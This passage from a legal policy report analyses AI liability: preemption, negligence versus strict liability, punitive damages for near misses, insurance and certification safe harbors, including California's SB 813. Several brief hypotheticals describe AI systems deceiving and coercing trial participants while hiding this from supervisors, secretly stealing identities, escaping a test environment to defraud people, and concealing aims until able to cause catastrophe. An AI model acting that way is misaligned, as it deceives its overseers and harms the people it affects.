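Differences between rulings can also help courts correct mistakes. The court in *Larsen* was not bound by another appeals court's earlier ruling on crash safety, so it rejected that ruling, and its view eventually prevailed. If the earlier ruling had been binding nationwide, the mistake might have lasted much longer. Courts are just as likely to make early mistakes about AI, so it is useful if a bad ruling in one state does not bind the others.

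The comparison of states to laboratories is weaker for frontier models because a developer usually sells the same model everywhere. If a California verdict persuades it to add a safeguard, people in Florida get the safeguard too, and researchers cannot compare accident rates in the two states to learn whether California's rule works. The state with the strictest rule may also end up setting policy for people who cannot vote there.

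Dean Ball makes a related argument for national rules in the findings of his draft federal statute, warning that differing state rules on how developers design, train and test models would burden commerce and fragment safety practices. But the draft would preserve general state laws, including the common law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* goes further in protecting lawsuits. It argues that Congress should not preempt common-law claims, and that complying with federal rules should not create a safe harbor or even a presumption against liability.

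Uniformity is most valuable for detailed rules that developers must follow before they release a model. Fifty different reporting forms would waste effort without making anyone safer. The case for uniformity is weaker for negligence, because every state already requires reasonable care in similar words. Much of the uncertainty is about what a jury will consider reasonable, and a federal duty of care would not settle that.

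Congress may find it hard to regulate design nationally while leaving tort law entirely to the states, because a jury that finds a developer negligent for skipping a test in effect tells other developers to run it. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Riegel*, so if Congress wants to keep these lawsuits, it would need to say so clearly and avoid giving developers the kind of protected choice that defeated the claim in *Geier*.

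## Catastrophic harm, insurance and strict liability

Even if every state applied the same law, the threat of damages would deter a developer less once a harm exceeded what it could pay, because a larger disaster would cost it nothing extra. Some scholars would make developers pay regardless of fault (strict liability) or require them to buy insurance. Others think that negligence handles very large harms better than strict liability, but that no liability rule is enough.

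### When the developer cannot pay

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a 0.5% chance of causing $50 billion in harm, perhaps by helping someone shut down a power grid. A $40 million precaution would cut the chance to 0.2%. Expected harm would fall from $250 million to $100 million, so the precaution is worth buying. A developer that could pay the full $50 billion would buy it under either strict liability or negligence.

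But suppose the developer has only $10 billion to lose. The table shows what it would then expect to pay.

| Rule and choice | Precaution | Expected damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, skips the precaution | $0 | $50 million | $50 million |
| Strict liability, takes the precaution | $40 million | $20 million | $60 million |
| Negligence, skips the precaution | $0 | $50 million | $50 million |
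| Negligence, takes the precaution | $40 million | $0 | $40 million |

Under strict liability, the developer pays after a disaster whether or not it took the precaution. The precaution lowers its expected damages by only $30 million, so the developer saves $10 million by skipping it. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing because it was careful, so it saves $10 million by taking it. Ramakrishnan uses this familiar result from law and economics to defend negligence, and adds that a negligence rule would give a company's lawyers more influence, because they could tell executives that following best practice offers some protection against bankruptcy.

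This result assumes that courts identify the precaution correctly and that the developer expects them to. If the developer thinks a jury is less than 80% likely to find it negligent for skipping the precaution, it expects to pay less than $40 million and will skip the precaution. The precaution also stops saving money if a careful developer would still be more likely than not to lose in court, which is a realistic concern because of hindsight bias after a $50 billion disaster.

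The table also assumes that victims can prove causation. The precaution would prevent three out of five disasters, so victims could normally show that it would *probably* have prevented theirs. If courts could instead tell which disasters would have happened anyway, the developer would pay only for those the precaution would have prevented. Its expected damages for skipping the precaution would fall to $30 million, so the developer would skip it even under negligence.

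Victims may also do worse under negligence, because they receive nothing if a careful developer's model causes the disaster. Under strict liability, they would share $10 billion, or 20 cents for each dollar they lost.

The threat of bankruptcy can make a company more reckless. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has caused enormous harm and is awaiting trial. It has little left to lose, and only a huge profit could save it, so it may gamble on building a more powerful model even faster.

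### The case for strict liability

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) compares the danger from frontier AI to pollution, because developers collect the profits while strangers bear much of the risk. Governments can tax carbon emissions because the damage from each ton is fairly easy to estimate. It is much harder to measure how much a particular decision by an AI developer adds to the risk, so Weil would make developers pay for the harm after it happens.

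Weil doubts that negligence can do this, because courts ask narrow questions about what a defendant did. When the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been safer. A developer that ran the usual tests might avoid liability even if its engineers knew that the safeguards would probably fail. Strict liability would give that developer a reason to delay the release or invent better safeguards.

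Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts should treat frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Under the Restatement volume on physical and emotional harm, an activity qualifies if it creates a highly significant risk even when everyone is careful and is not in common usage. Henson (2024) argues in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* that AI fits this category because its creators admit they do not know what it can do.

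A legislature could also write a narrower rule. Weil helped design Rhode Island's SB 358, a 2025 bill about AI systems that injure people other than their users. Under the bill, if a user told an AI agent to start a profitable internet business and the agent secretly stole people's identities, the victims could sue the developer without identifying a precaution it had missed. They would have to show that a human who did the same thing would have committed a tort, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the agent intended or could have foreseen the thefts.

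AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) objects that such a law could punish a developer that had taken considerable care, and that judges may lack the expertise to apply it well. Weil replies that governments' limited expertise is a reason to rely on liability, because liability makes companies use their own expertise. Weil adds that strict liability would give developers similar incentives in every state that adopted it. In 2024, Weil had argued that strict liability is easier for courts to apply than negligence because they don't have to decide which precautions were reasonable.

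### Damages for disasters that did not happen

Strict liability alone does not solve the bankruptcy problem. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that this is a serious gap because most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate. Weil would therefore have courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

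In Weil's main example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. Suppose the jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants would receive $20 million in punitive damages.

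Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a general formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. C_P is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and C_T is the total compensable harm the developer's conduct was expected to cause. The last fraction adjusts for how closely the plaintiff's type of injury is connected to the catastrophic risk. E_P measures how much that risk falls when precautions make such injuries less likely, and E_A is the average across all types of injury. The trial participants all suffered the same type of injury, so the last fraction is 1. Each suffered a hundredth of the harm and receives a hundredth of $2 billion.

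The $20 million figure assumes that the accident was certain to happen. If the chance was only 10%, the developer would have expected to pay $200 million in punitive damages for creating an expected loss of $2 billion. Awards ten times larger would correct this, but they would total $20 billion, which could itself bankrupt the developer. Weil accepts that the method works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. For a developer with $10 billion to lose, ten near misses per catastrophe would be enough to cover harms of up to about $100 billion, while a $1 trillion harm would require a hundred. Nobody knows the real ratio, and a model that concealed its aims until it could do great damage might produce no near misses at all.

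This use of punitive damages also faces legal obstacles. Courts normally require malice or recklessness, though Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change this. The Constitution sets further limits that states cannot change. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensatory damages, and in this example they are 200 times as large. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case. A developer would argue that punishing it for endangering the whole world is even less acceptable.

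Jurors would also have to estimate the 0.2%. Weil suggests using model evaluations to assess whether a system could cause a particular catastrophe and how likely it is to do so. Jurors should judge this risk as it looked when the developer made its decision, without counting the accident as evidence. The students in the drawbridge experiment were bad at this even after a judge's warning. Weil replies that regulators must estimate the same risks with even less information. That is a fair answer to people who prefer regulation, but it doesn't make the jury's estimate more reliable.

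### Lost benefits, misuse and scope

Ramakrishnan expects strict liability to make developers hold back useful capabilities, because they collect only part of a model's benefits. Many people who use consumer chatbots have mental health problems, so a developer facing strict liability might also prefer to sell to businesses, even if the public would benefit more from a chatbot. Liability has probably driven some vaccine makers out of the market in the same way.

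Weil expects developers to respond mainly by making their models safer. This is plausible if they can reduce the risks without losing much of the benefit. Better protection against theft of a model's weights, for example, takes almost nothing away from users. Weil's expectation is less plausible for a medical chatbot that makes a reasonable but wrong diagnosis, since the easiest way to avoid such mistakes is to stop offering diagnoses.

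Strict liability could also make developers pay for other people's misuse. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that obtains a model's weights and carelessly retrains the model to diagnose rare diseases. If a wrong diagnosis harms a patient, a general rule of strict liability would make the original developer pay, even if it had no reason to distrust the university. Developers would find such risks hard to insure because people can modify a general-purpose model in many ways. California's highest court cited a similar concern when it refused to hold parts makers liable for other companies' defective products.

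Weil's proposal is narrower than the rule in this example. It would cover foreseeable harms that arise from what makes frontier AI inherently dangerous, which might exclude a university's ordinary carelessness. But a narrower rule requires courts to decide which capabilities are abnormally dangerous. A model that can attack a power grid on its own seems to qualify. A model that finds flaws in complex software is a less clear case, and the same skill helps defenders repair those flaws. Ramakrishnan argues that these capabilities differ mainly in how much risk they create, which courts already consider in negligence cases.

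The common-usage requirement is another obstacle to strict liability. Few companies can train a frontier model today, but dangerous capabilities will probably spread as more developers catch up. Courts might then consider the activity too common for strict liability just as the danger grows. Even if they didn't, victims of more ordinary failures would still have to rely on negligence.

Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence is broader than Weil believes. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too dangerous for anyone to use. A court could likewise find it negligent to release a model whose risks nobody knows how to control. Few juries would excuse a developer because its model was impossible to make safe. However, a model with millions of satisfied users would rarely count as too dangerous for anyone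 to use, and the judge in *Walters* rejected the argument that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all. Weil's prediction is probably closer to what most courts will do, at least until a model causes much worse harm than a false statement.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, will apply a milder form of strict liability from December 9, 2026. Injured people will have to prove that a product was defective, but not that its maker was careless. The directive does not cover harm from a model that is not legally defective, and it does not provide for punitive damages.

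### Why developers may avoid looking for risks

Thorough testing can help a developer prove that it was careful. But the results can help plaintiffs prove that a model causes a certain type of harm and that the developer knew about it, which could justify punitive damages. Makers of cars and chemicals have the same reason to avoid looking for risks, but federal regulators can make them investigate or report dangers. Ramakrishnan thinks this incentive is an especially serious problem in frontier AI because the field has no comparable federal regulator and society depends heavily on developers to discover the risks.

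The same incentive can affect how a company releases a model. If it keeps the weights and offers access online, its logs may show that a hacker used the model. If it publishes the weights, there may be no logs, so the hacker's victims will find it harder to prove causation. A company could therefore reduce its liability by choosing the riskier kind of release. Under negligence, choosing it without a good reason is itself evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan points out that strict liability has nothing similar to offset the incentive.

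Punitive damages for near misses could make developers even more reluctant to investigate catastrophic risks, because a company's own estimate of those risks would be strong evidence for a larger award. Weil would partly prevent this by basing the award on what the developer should have known as well as what it did know. But if nobody ran a test, a plaintiff may struggle to show what it would have found.

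Ramakrishnan suggests several changes that legislatures could make:

- require a developer that loses a tort suit to pay extra damages if it did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm
- require extra damages if it had not hired independent experts to look for such risks
- make its directors and officers personally liable for certain catastrophes if it had not hired such experts
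- penalize it for a catastrophe that it might have prevented with a precaution a similar developer was already using

Extra damages do little to deter a company that is already bankrupt, so personal liability would probably do more to prevent catastrophes. The penalty for omitting a competitor's precaution would make the most careful company's practice close to a legal minimum. This could spread good safeguards quickly, but it might also pressure developers to copy expensive ones that do not suit their models.

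Ramakrishnan doubts that such changes would be enough, because developers would still have reasons to avoid creating evidence against themselves and some harms would still be too large to pay for. Ramakrishnan concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and that government officials or independent experts must check their work before anyone is hurt.

### What insurers cover and exclude

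Insurance can pay victims when a company's own assets run out. For years, many business policies covered AI-related losses without mentioning AI, which insurers call silent coverage. The law firm Fenwick gives as examples a cyber policy that pays for a data breach involving an AI system and a technology policy that pays for a software failure.

Insurers are starting to exclude these risks. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for the industry, introduced three optional exclusions for commercial general liability insurance. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI. The other two remove only part of this coverage. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*,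 the forms define generative AI as a trained system that can create content or responses, including code. This definition clearly includes chatbots and probably includes most AI agents.

Another insurer, Berkley, has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect directors, professionals and people who manage others' money. It applies to almost any use or development of AI, as Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) explains. Insurers are probably cautious partly because the number of AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to a study by the insurance broker Gallagher.

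It is unclear how many policies now contain these exclusions. In July, someone who helped write the ISO forms told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that the exclusions were spreading by November and that most businesses had not checked their coverage. Competition may slow the trend, since some insurers could cover AI for a higher premium.

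These exclusions could matter most for businesses that deploy AI. The bankrupt clinic in the earlier example had no insurance, and a clinic whose policy excludes generative AI would leave its patients in the same position. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the government to help strengthen the market for AI insurance.

Frontier developers may be unable to insure their largest risks at any price. Anthropic warned in October 2026, in its IPO filing, that losses from a catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) adds that the company's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which is small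 compared with the harms in this section's examples. Companies include many warnings in such filings to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits, so this one is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. But a future plaintiff could cite it to show that Anthropic foresaw the danger.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil would require developers to carry more liability insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase. A developer that could not buy enough coverage or raise enough money to cover the risk itself would not be allowed to deploy the model. An insurer would have to examine the danger before release, and the developer would start paying for it immediately.

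Even partial coverage could change the result in the $50 billion example. Suppose the law requires $5 billion of insurance on top of the developer's own $10 billion. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would be $25 million without the precaution and $10 million with it. Under strict liability, the developer's total expected cost would be $75 million without the precaution and $70 million with it, so the developer would take the precaution.

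This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer took the precaution and how much it helps. If the premium stayed at $25 million either way, the developer would again save $10 million by skipping the precaution. Insurers usually price risk from large numbers of past claims, but nobody has such data for AI catastrophes. They would instead need reliable evaluations of each model, which developers may be reluctant to share. If insurers remained unwilling to cover frontier models, a high insurance requirement would in effect ban any developer that could not cover the risk itself.

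### A nuclear-style pool

Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as a model for AI. The act requires operators of large nuclear reactors to buy private insurance, currently $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The act caps liability at that level and leaves Congress to decide how to compensate the remaining victims.

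A similar pool for AI would help victims more than it would deter carelessness. Suppose five frontier developers each had to contribute up to $5 billion after a disaster, and owed nothing more. The victims of the $50 billion harm would receive $25 billion, compared with $10 billion from the responsible developer alone. But that developer could lose only $5 billion, so the $40 million precaution would save it $15 million in expected payments. It would have even less reason to buy the precaution than without the pool.

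Weil rejects the Price-Anderson model for AI. Regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, so the law can rely on safety rules and use liability mainly to compensate victims. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee the safety of very capable AI models, so Weil wants their developers to bear as much of the catastrophic risk as possible.

However, a pool would give competitors a reason to supervise one another. The precaution would save the other four developers $60 million in expected contributions, so together they would gain by insisting on it or even paying for it. Nuclear operators set up a joint inspection body after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. AI companies might find this harder, because inspectors would need access to closely guarded secrets. Congress could also create a pool without capping the responsible developer's own liability. That developer would then have to pay out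 everything it had before the others contributed, so victims would receive more and the pool would not weaken the developer's reasons to be careful.

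## Giving a certificate legal weight

Ramakrishnan wants officials or independent experts to check developers' safety work before a model hurts anyone. If a model passes such a check and later injures someone, a court has to decide how much weight to give the check. A certifying body is a private organization that the government authorizes to set or apply safety criteria and to attest that a developer meets them. Its certificate could be one more piece of evidence for the jury, or it could end the case. California lawmakers considered both possibilities in SB 813, and the law they passed in 2026 is close to the first.

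### How certification would work

The idea draws heavily on *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their system, the government licenses several private regulators, and each company must choose one but may switch. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as fewer accidents, and the private regulators compete to achieve them efficiently.

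Suppose a state wants fewer AI-assisted cyberattacks. Its legislature creates a commission to license private bodies that can help. An applicant shows the commission its staff, funding and plan. Once licensed, the applicant writes detailed criteria. One might require a developer to let outside experts spend 500 hours trying to break into a test network with the model's help, and to repeat the exercise after every major update.

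A developer that wants a certificate pays the body and opens its records to an audit. If the developer meets the criteria, it receives a certificate for a fixed period and must pass another audit to renew it. The body can withdraw the certificate if the developer stops meeting the criteria, and the commission can revoke the license of a body that does its job badly.

Illinois's auditors will check each developer against the safety framework that the developer wrote. A certifying body instead writes the criteria itself, so a developer can't pass by promising very little. The body can also change the criteria when testing methods improve, without waiting for a new statute or a verdict.

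### Ball's proposal

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) adapted regulatory markets to frontier AI and made them voluntary. A certified developer would receive a safe harbor from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models. In the earlier example, someone used a developer's model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient was hurt. If the developer had been certified, the patient could not recover damages from it for ordinary carelessness.

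She could still recover if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Gross negligence is roughly an extreme lack of care, and recklessness means ignoring a known, serious risk. A developer would lose its protection for hiding a failed test from the certifying body, but not for choosing a slightly inadequate test. Many cases would fall in between. Plaintiffs' lawyers would allege gross negligence whenever they plausibly could, so courts would still spend time deciding how careless certified developers had been.

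Under the proposal in Ball's paper, certified developers would still face some claims. A developer would remain liable for harm from its own use of its models, such as when a model escapes a testing environment and defrauds strangers. A certificate would therefore not have protected OpenAI from claims over the model that escaped in July 2026. Consumer protection statutes would also still apply, so state attorneys general could bring suits much like those that eight of them filed in October.

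A shorter version of the proposal, which Ball published in Hyperdimensional, offers developers a broader safe harbor, from *all* tort liability in the state, with the same exceptions. The Florida pastor who says ChatGPT's medical advice delayed his treatment did not misuse anything, so he could sue a certified developer for ordinary negligence under the paper's version but not under the shorter one.

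Ball mainly argues that frontier models will be a platform for almost everything else, like electricity or the telephone network. A fraud victim cannot sue the phone company for carrying the fraudster's calls. Ball also imagines someone who discovers a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence, and asks whether a person who sells the water should pay for everything the drinkers do. The comparison with utilities is only partly convincing, because developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and can often see how people use them, so they have much more control over misuse than an electricity company does. Ball's point is stronger for general abilities, such as teaching people to code, but Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would rarely be negligent for providing those anyway.

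Ball also shares Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages developers from disclosing risks, since a developer that doesn't disclose a risk can later claim it was unforeseeable. Ramakrishnan would respond with extra penalties, while Ball would remove much of the liability that discourages disclosure.

Victims would bear much of the cost of this arrangement. Ball notes that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal program for vaccine injuries. But that program pays victims from a fund, and Ball does not propose one for AI. The hospital patient would receive nothing from a certified developer that was merely careless.

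Some of Ball's alternatives would give developers less protection. The safe harbor could cover only incidents below a certain size, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that, the developer would get a rebuttable presumption that it took reasonable care, or no protection at all. This would preserve liability for the worst disasters, though developers are least able to pay for those. Another option is to replace the whole safe harbor with a presumption against all tort claims. Ball expects some developers would then choose not to join.

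To keep developers from choosing the most lenient certifying body, Ball would let the government revoke that body's license, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. In Ball's example, a body secretly lets one company skip an expensive defense against a known attack, and hackers steal data from hundreds of millions of users. The body loses its license, and its other client, which did nothing wrong, has to find a new certifying body.

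### From evidence to immunity

A legislature has many options between ignoring a certificate and letting it defeat every claim. Suppose the hospital patient has $1 million in medical bills and lost earnings, and a jury values her pain and suffering at $2 million. The developer had a valid certificate but cut short the hacking test on its latest update, and the patient can prove that the full test would have led to a fix. The jury considers this careless but not reckless. Assume that nobody else shares the blame. The table shows what the developer would owe her.

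| Weight of the certificate | What it does in court | The patient receives |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The jury considers it alongside the shortened test | $3 million |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes the developer took care until she offers evidence that it did not | $3 million |
| Limit on damages | The law caps her pain and suffering award, here at $500,000 | $1.5 million |
| Affirmative defense | The developer proves it had a certificate and defeats her claim | Nothing |
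| Immunity | The judge dismisses her case at the start | Nothing |

Courts already admit compliance with voluntary standards as evidence, so a certificate would probably be admissible even if no statute mentioned it. It would help the developer most if the developer had run the full test. Here, the patient can argue that the developer failed to do what its certifying body required, so the certification criteria may help her more than the certificate helps the developer.

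A rebuttable presumption of care may add little to treating the certificate as evidence. The patient already has to prove that the developer was careless, so a rule that assumes care until she offers contrary evidence mostly repeats what the law requires of her. The presumption could make a difference if she had no direct proof and wanted the jury to infer carelessness from the model's behavior. It would not help the developer against a strict products liability claim, because the developer's care is not the issue there.

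Legislatures can make a presumption harder to rebut by requiring "clear and convincing" evidence, which means that carelessness must be highly probable, not just more likely than not. If the jurors thought there was a 60% chance that the developer had been careless, the patient would win under the ordinary rule and lose under the stricter one. Legislatures can also restrict which arguments can rebut the presumption. Texas, for example, presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a design that met mandatory federal safety standards. A plaintiff can rebut this by showing that the standards were inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld information from the government.

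A limit on damages reduces what the patient receives but still lets a court decide whether the developer was careless, so other developers could still learn from the rulings. A limit that applied only to punitive damages would not reduce this patient's award, since the developer was not reckless.

With an affirmative defense, the developer has to prove that it qualifies. The patient can demand documents about whether the certificate covered the updated model and whether any exception applies. Her lawyers may well learn of the shortened test, but that will not help her unless shortening it was more than ordinary carelessness.

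Immunity protects a defendant from the lawsuit itself, ideally before the expensive exchange of evidence begins. Federal law gives the makers of COVID vaccines this protection. Injured people can generally sue them only for willful misconduct and otherwise have to apply to a federal compensation fund. A simple affirmative defense can have almost the same effect as immunity, because a judge may decide early on whether the defendant had a certificate.

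The more protection a certificate offers, the more developers will want one. Suppose a developer expects to pay $20 million a year in damages, and certification would cost $8 million a year. If the certificate is only evidence and reduces expected damages by a quarter, it saves $5 million, so the developer doesn't apply. If the certificate defeats every claim, it saves $20 million, and the developer applies. But victims then go uncompensated for any harm the certifying body's criteria fail to prevent.

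### Safe harbors in existing state law

The closest existing model is an Ohio cybersecurity law from 2018. Under it, a company that maintains a written security program based on a recognized framework, such as one of NIST's, has an affirmative defense to tort claims that its poor security caused a data breach. When a new version of the framework appears, the company has a year to comply with it. Ohio does not require anyone to certify the program in advance, so the company must prove in court that it followed the framework. A plaintiff can challenge that proof, which would be harder if a certificate settled the matter.

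Connecticut gives less protection. A 2021 law bars its courts from awarding punitive damages for a data breach if the company followed a recognized framework, unless the company was grossly negligent or worse. Victims can still recover their losses.

State AI laws have borrowed this approach, but mostly for disputes with the government. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations* describes an affirmative defense in Texas's AI law for developers and deployers that comply with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or a similar framework. The statute also requires the company to have discovered its violation through an internal review. Only the state attorney general can enforce the Texas law, so the defense would not affect the hospital patient's negligence suit.

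Colorado's 2024 AI Act also rewarded companies for following a recognized framework, but the state replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the new law, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes that the new law drops the affirmative defenses and the duty to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. Injured people have not lost or gained much from the change, because the old safe harbor applied to enforcement by the attorney general, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains, and only the attorney general can enforce the new law.

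Fryc lists bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that would protect developers from product liability suits if they followed industry best practices in testing and auditing their systems. A developer would also have to send the state attorney general a data sheet on the system's intended uses, its training data, its foreseeable risks and the results of adversarial testing. These bills rely on the developer's own account of its work, without a certifying body to check it.

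### SB 813 as a liability shield

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records, as the old versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. A month later, an entirely new text about AI replaced it. The new text required California's attorney general to designate at least one certifying body, called a multistakeholder regulatory organization (MRO), with each designation lasting three years. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, considered itself one of the few organizations qualified to become an MRO.

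The March 2025 text made certification an affirmative defense to claims for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. This was much stronger than the protection in Ball's paper. A certified developer could escape liability even if it had been reckless or grossly negligent, and the defense was not limited to misuse by others. It also protected companies that used a certified model, not just the developer. (Ball, although a fellow at Fathom, wrote that he had no role in drafting or reviewing any bill.)

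The defense depended on whether the model had a certificate when the injury happened, while negligence depends on whether the developer was careful when it made its decisions. Under the bill, a developer could have released a model carelessly, obtained a certificate a few months later and used it to defeat claims over later injuries.

Supporters thought private experts could keep up with AI better than a government agency could. A group of academics and civil society experts wrote that the bill would let independent experts set strong standards while remaining accountable to the government. In *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee agreed that independent evaluation was a worthwhile goal but strongly criticized the bill's shield.

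The committee's analysis gives the example of a company that buys a certified AI application for its self-driving cars. The company notices serious safety problems but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could hold neither the company nor the developer liable. The state could revoke the MRO's designation, but that would not compensate anyone.

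The committee also thought the shield would discourage companies from looking for problems, because a company that never examined a certified model could hardly be accused of intentional harm. Once certified, a developer would have little financial reason to do more than the certificate required, even if it discovered a new danger.

Ball's exceptions would address some of this, because a company that ignores serious safety problems is probably reckless. They would do less about a developer that meets the criteria and then stops trying, because it may be careless without being reckless. The threat of an ordinary negligence suit would normally keep such a developer alert.

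Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of plaintiffs' lawyers, argued that the shield was unnecessary. It said that a developer that followed an MRO's good standards could already tell a jury so, and that victims should not lose their claims because an MRO's standards were inadequate. The group has an obvious interest in preserving lawsuits, but it was right about how courts treat standards. Its argument does not explain why a developer would submit to a demanding audit for so little legal benefit. The committee suggested that customers and government buyers might trust a certified model more.

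Business groups also opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear and that the attorney general's office lacked the technical expertise to choose MROs. TechNet, a technology trade group, wanted California to rely on established standards bodies such as ISO.

### How the shield disappeared

Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to replace the affirmative defense with a weaker protection, a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had exercised reasonable care. The presumption would apply only to developers, so the self-driving car company in the Judiciary Committee's example would have lost its protection. The committee approved the bill by 10 votes to 0 in April 2025.

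The new presumption was weak because a plaintiff could overcome it by introducing admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The hospital patient could have done so with her evidence of the shortened test, which she would have needed anyway to prove negligence.

The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill in May 2025, and it did not move again until January 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). By then McNerney had removed the presumption. The revised bill renamed the MROs independent verification organizations (IVOs) and created a state commission to designate them. The Senate passed it by 31 votes to 7. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), TechNet still objected, now partly because the system "lacks clear incentives". That criticism was reasonable, because the program was voluntary and no longer offered any legal protection.

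In June 2026 McNerney amended the bill again to have the commission write two levels of standards. An AI system would meet the minimum standard if it complied with state law, and the advanced standard if it went substantially further. IVOs would be the expert auditors judging whether a system had gone further. Under the amended bill, failing to meet a standard would not by itself create liability.

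In July the Assembly's privacy committee proposed, and McNerney accepted, a clause under which an audit that followed one of the commission's standards would be relevant to a lawsuit but would not decide it. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) also includes the Chamber of Commerce's complaint that seven commissioners could not possibly understand AI in medicine, finance, transportation and every other field. The Chamber asked whether the standards would be advisory or, in effect, binding.

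The final version largely avoided those problems because it dropped both the commission and the job of writing the two levels of standards. In August, lawmakers gave the remaining work to the existing Government Operations Agency. Both houses passed the bill on August 30, with no votes against it in the Senate, and Governor Newsom signed it on September 9. He also signed AB 1405, which sets rules for AI auditors, as reported in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it thought a separate California system would fragment AI standards, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

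### What SB 813 provides now

SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027, but California will probably have no IVOs that day. The agency has until January 1, 2028, to write the application requirements, the criteria for choosing IVOs and the procedures for suspending or removing them. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an IVO as an AI auditor that the agency has designated for its demonstrated expertise. The IVO must know how to assess an AI system's risks and which metrics and methods to use.

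The law does not mention certificates or require IVOs to certify models. An IVO may still issue a certificate, but it gives the developer no special legal protection. The developer can pay the IVO at market rates for the assessment, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Each IVO must report every year, starting at least a year after the agency designates it, on its methods and on changes in its funding or governance that could affect its independence.

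The agency's role in setting standards is also modest, since it does not have to write a safety standard for models. It must identify and consider existing standards when it decides what makes a good IVO, and it must set up working groups to help identify them. These groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency must also publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

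Three provisions deal with lawsuits and legal duties:

- The law does not create liability "solely for failure to comply with a standard".
- Developers, deployers and operators do not have to hire an IVO or undergo an audit in order to do business in California.
- In a suit over harm from AI, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

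If the hospital attack happened after the system was running, the developer could tell the jury about its audit, and the patient could tell them about the shortened test. She would not have to overcome a presumption, and she could recover the full $3 million. She could also use the audit herself if its findings were unfavorable to the developer, because the clause covers any audit that followed an identified standard, regardless of the result.

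Suppose instead that the developer had never been audited. The patient could not win on that fact alone, but she could argue that a reasonable developer would have arranged an audit. She would have a harder time arguing that failure to meet a standard is negligence per se, because the law provides that such a failure does not create liability by itself.

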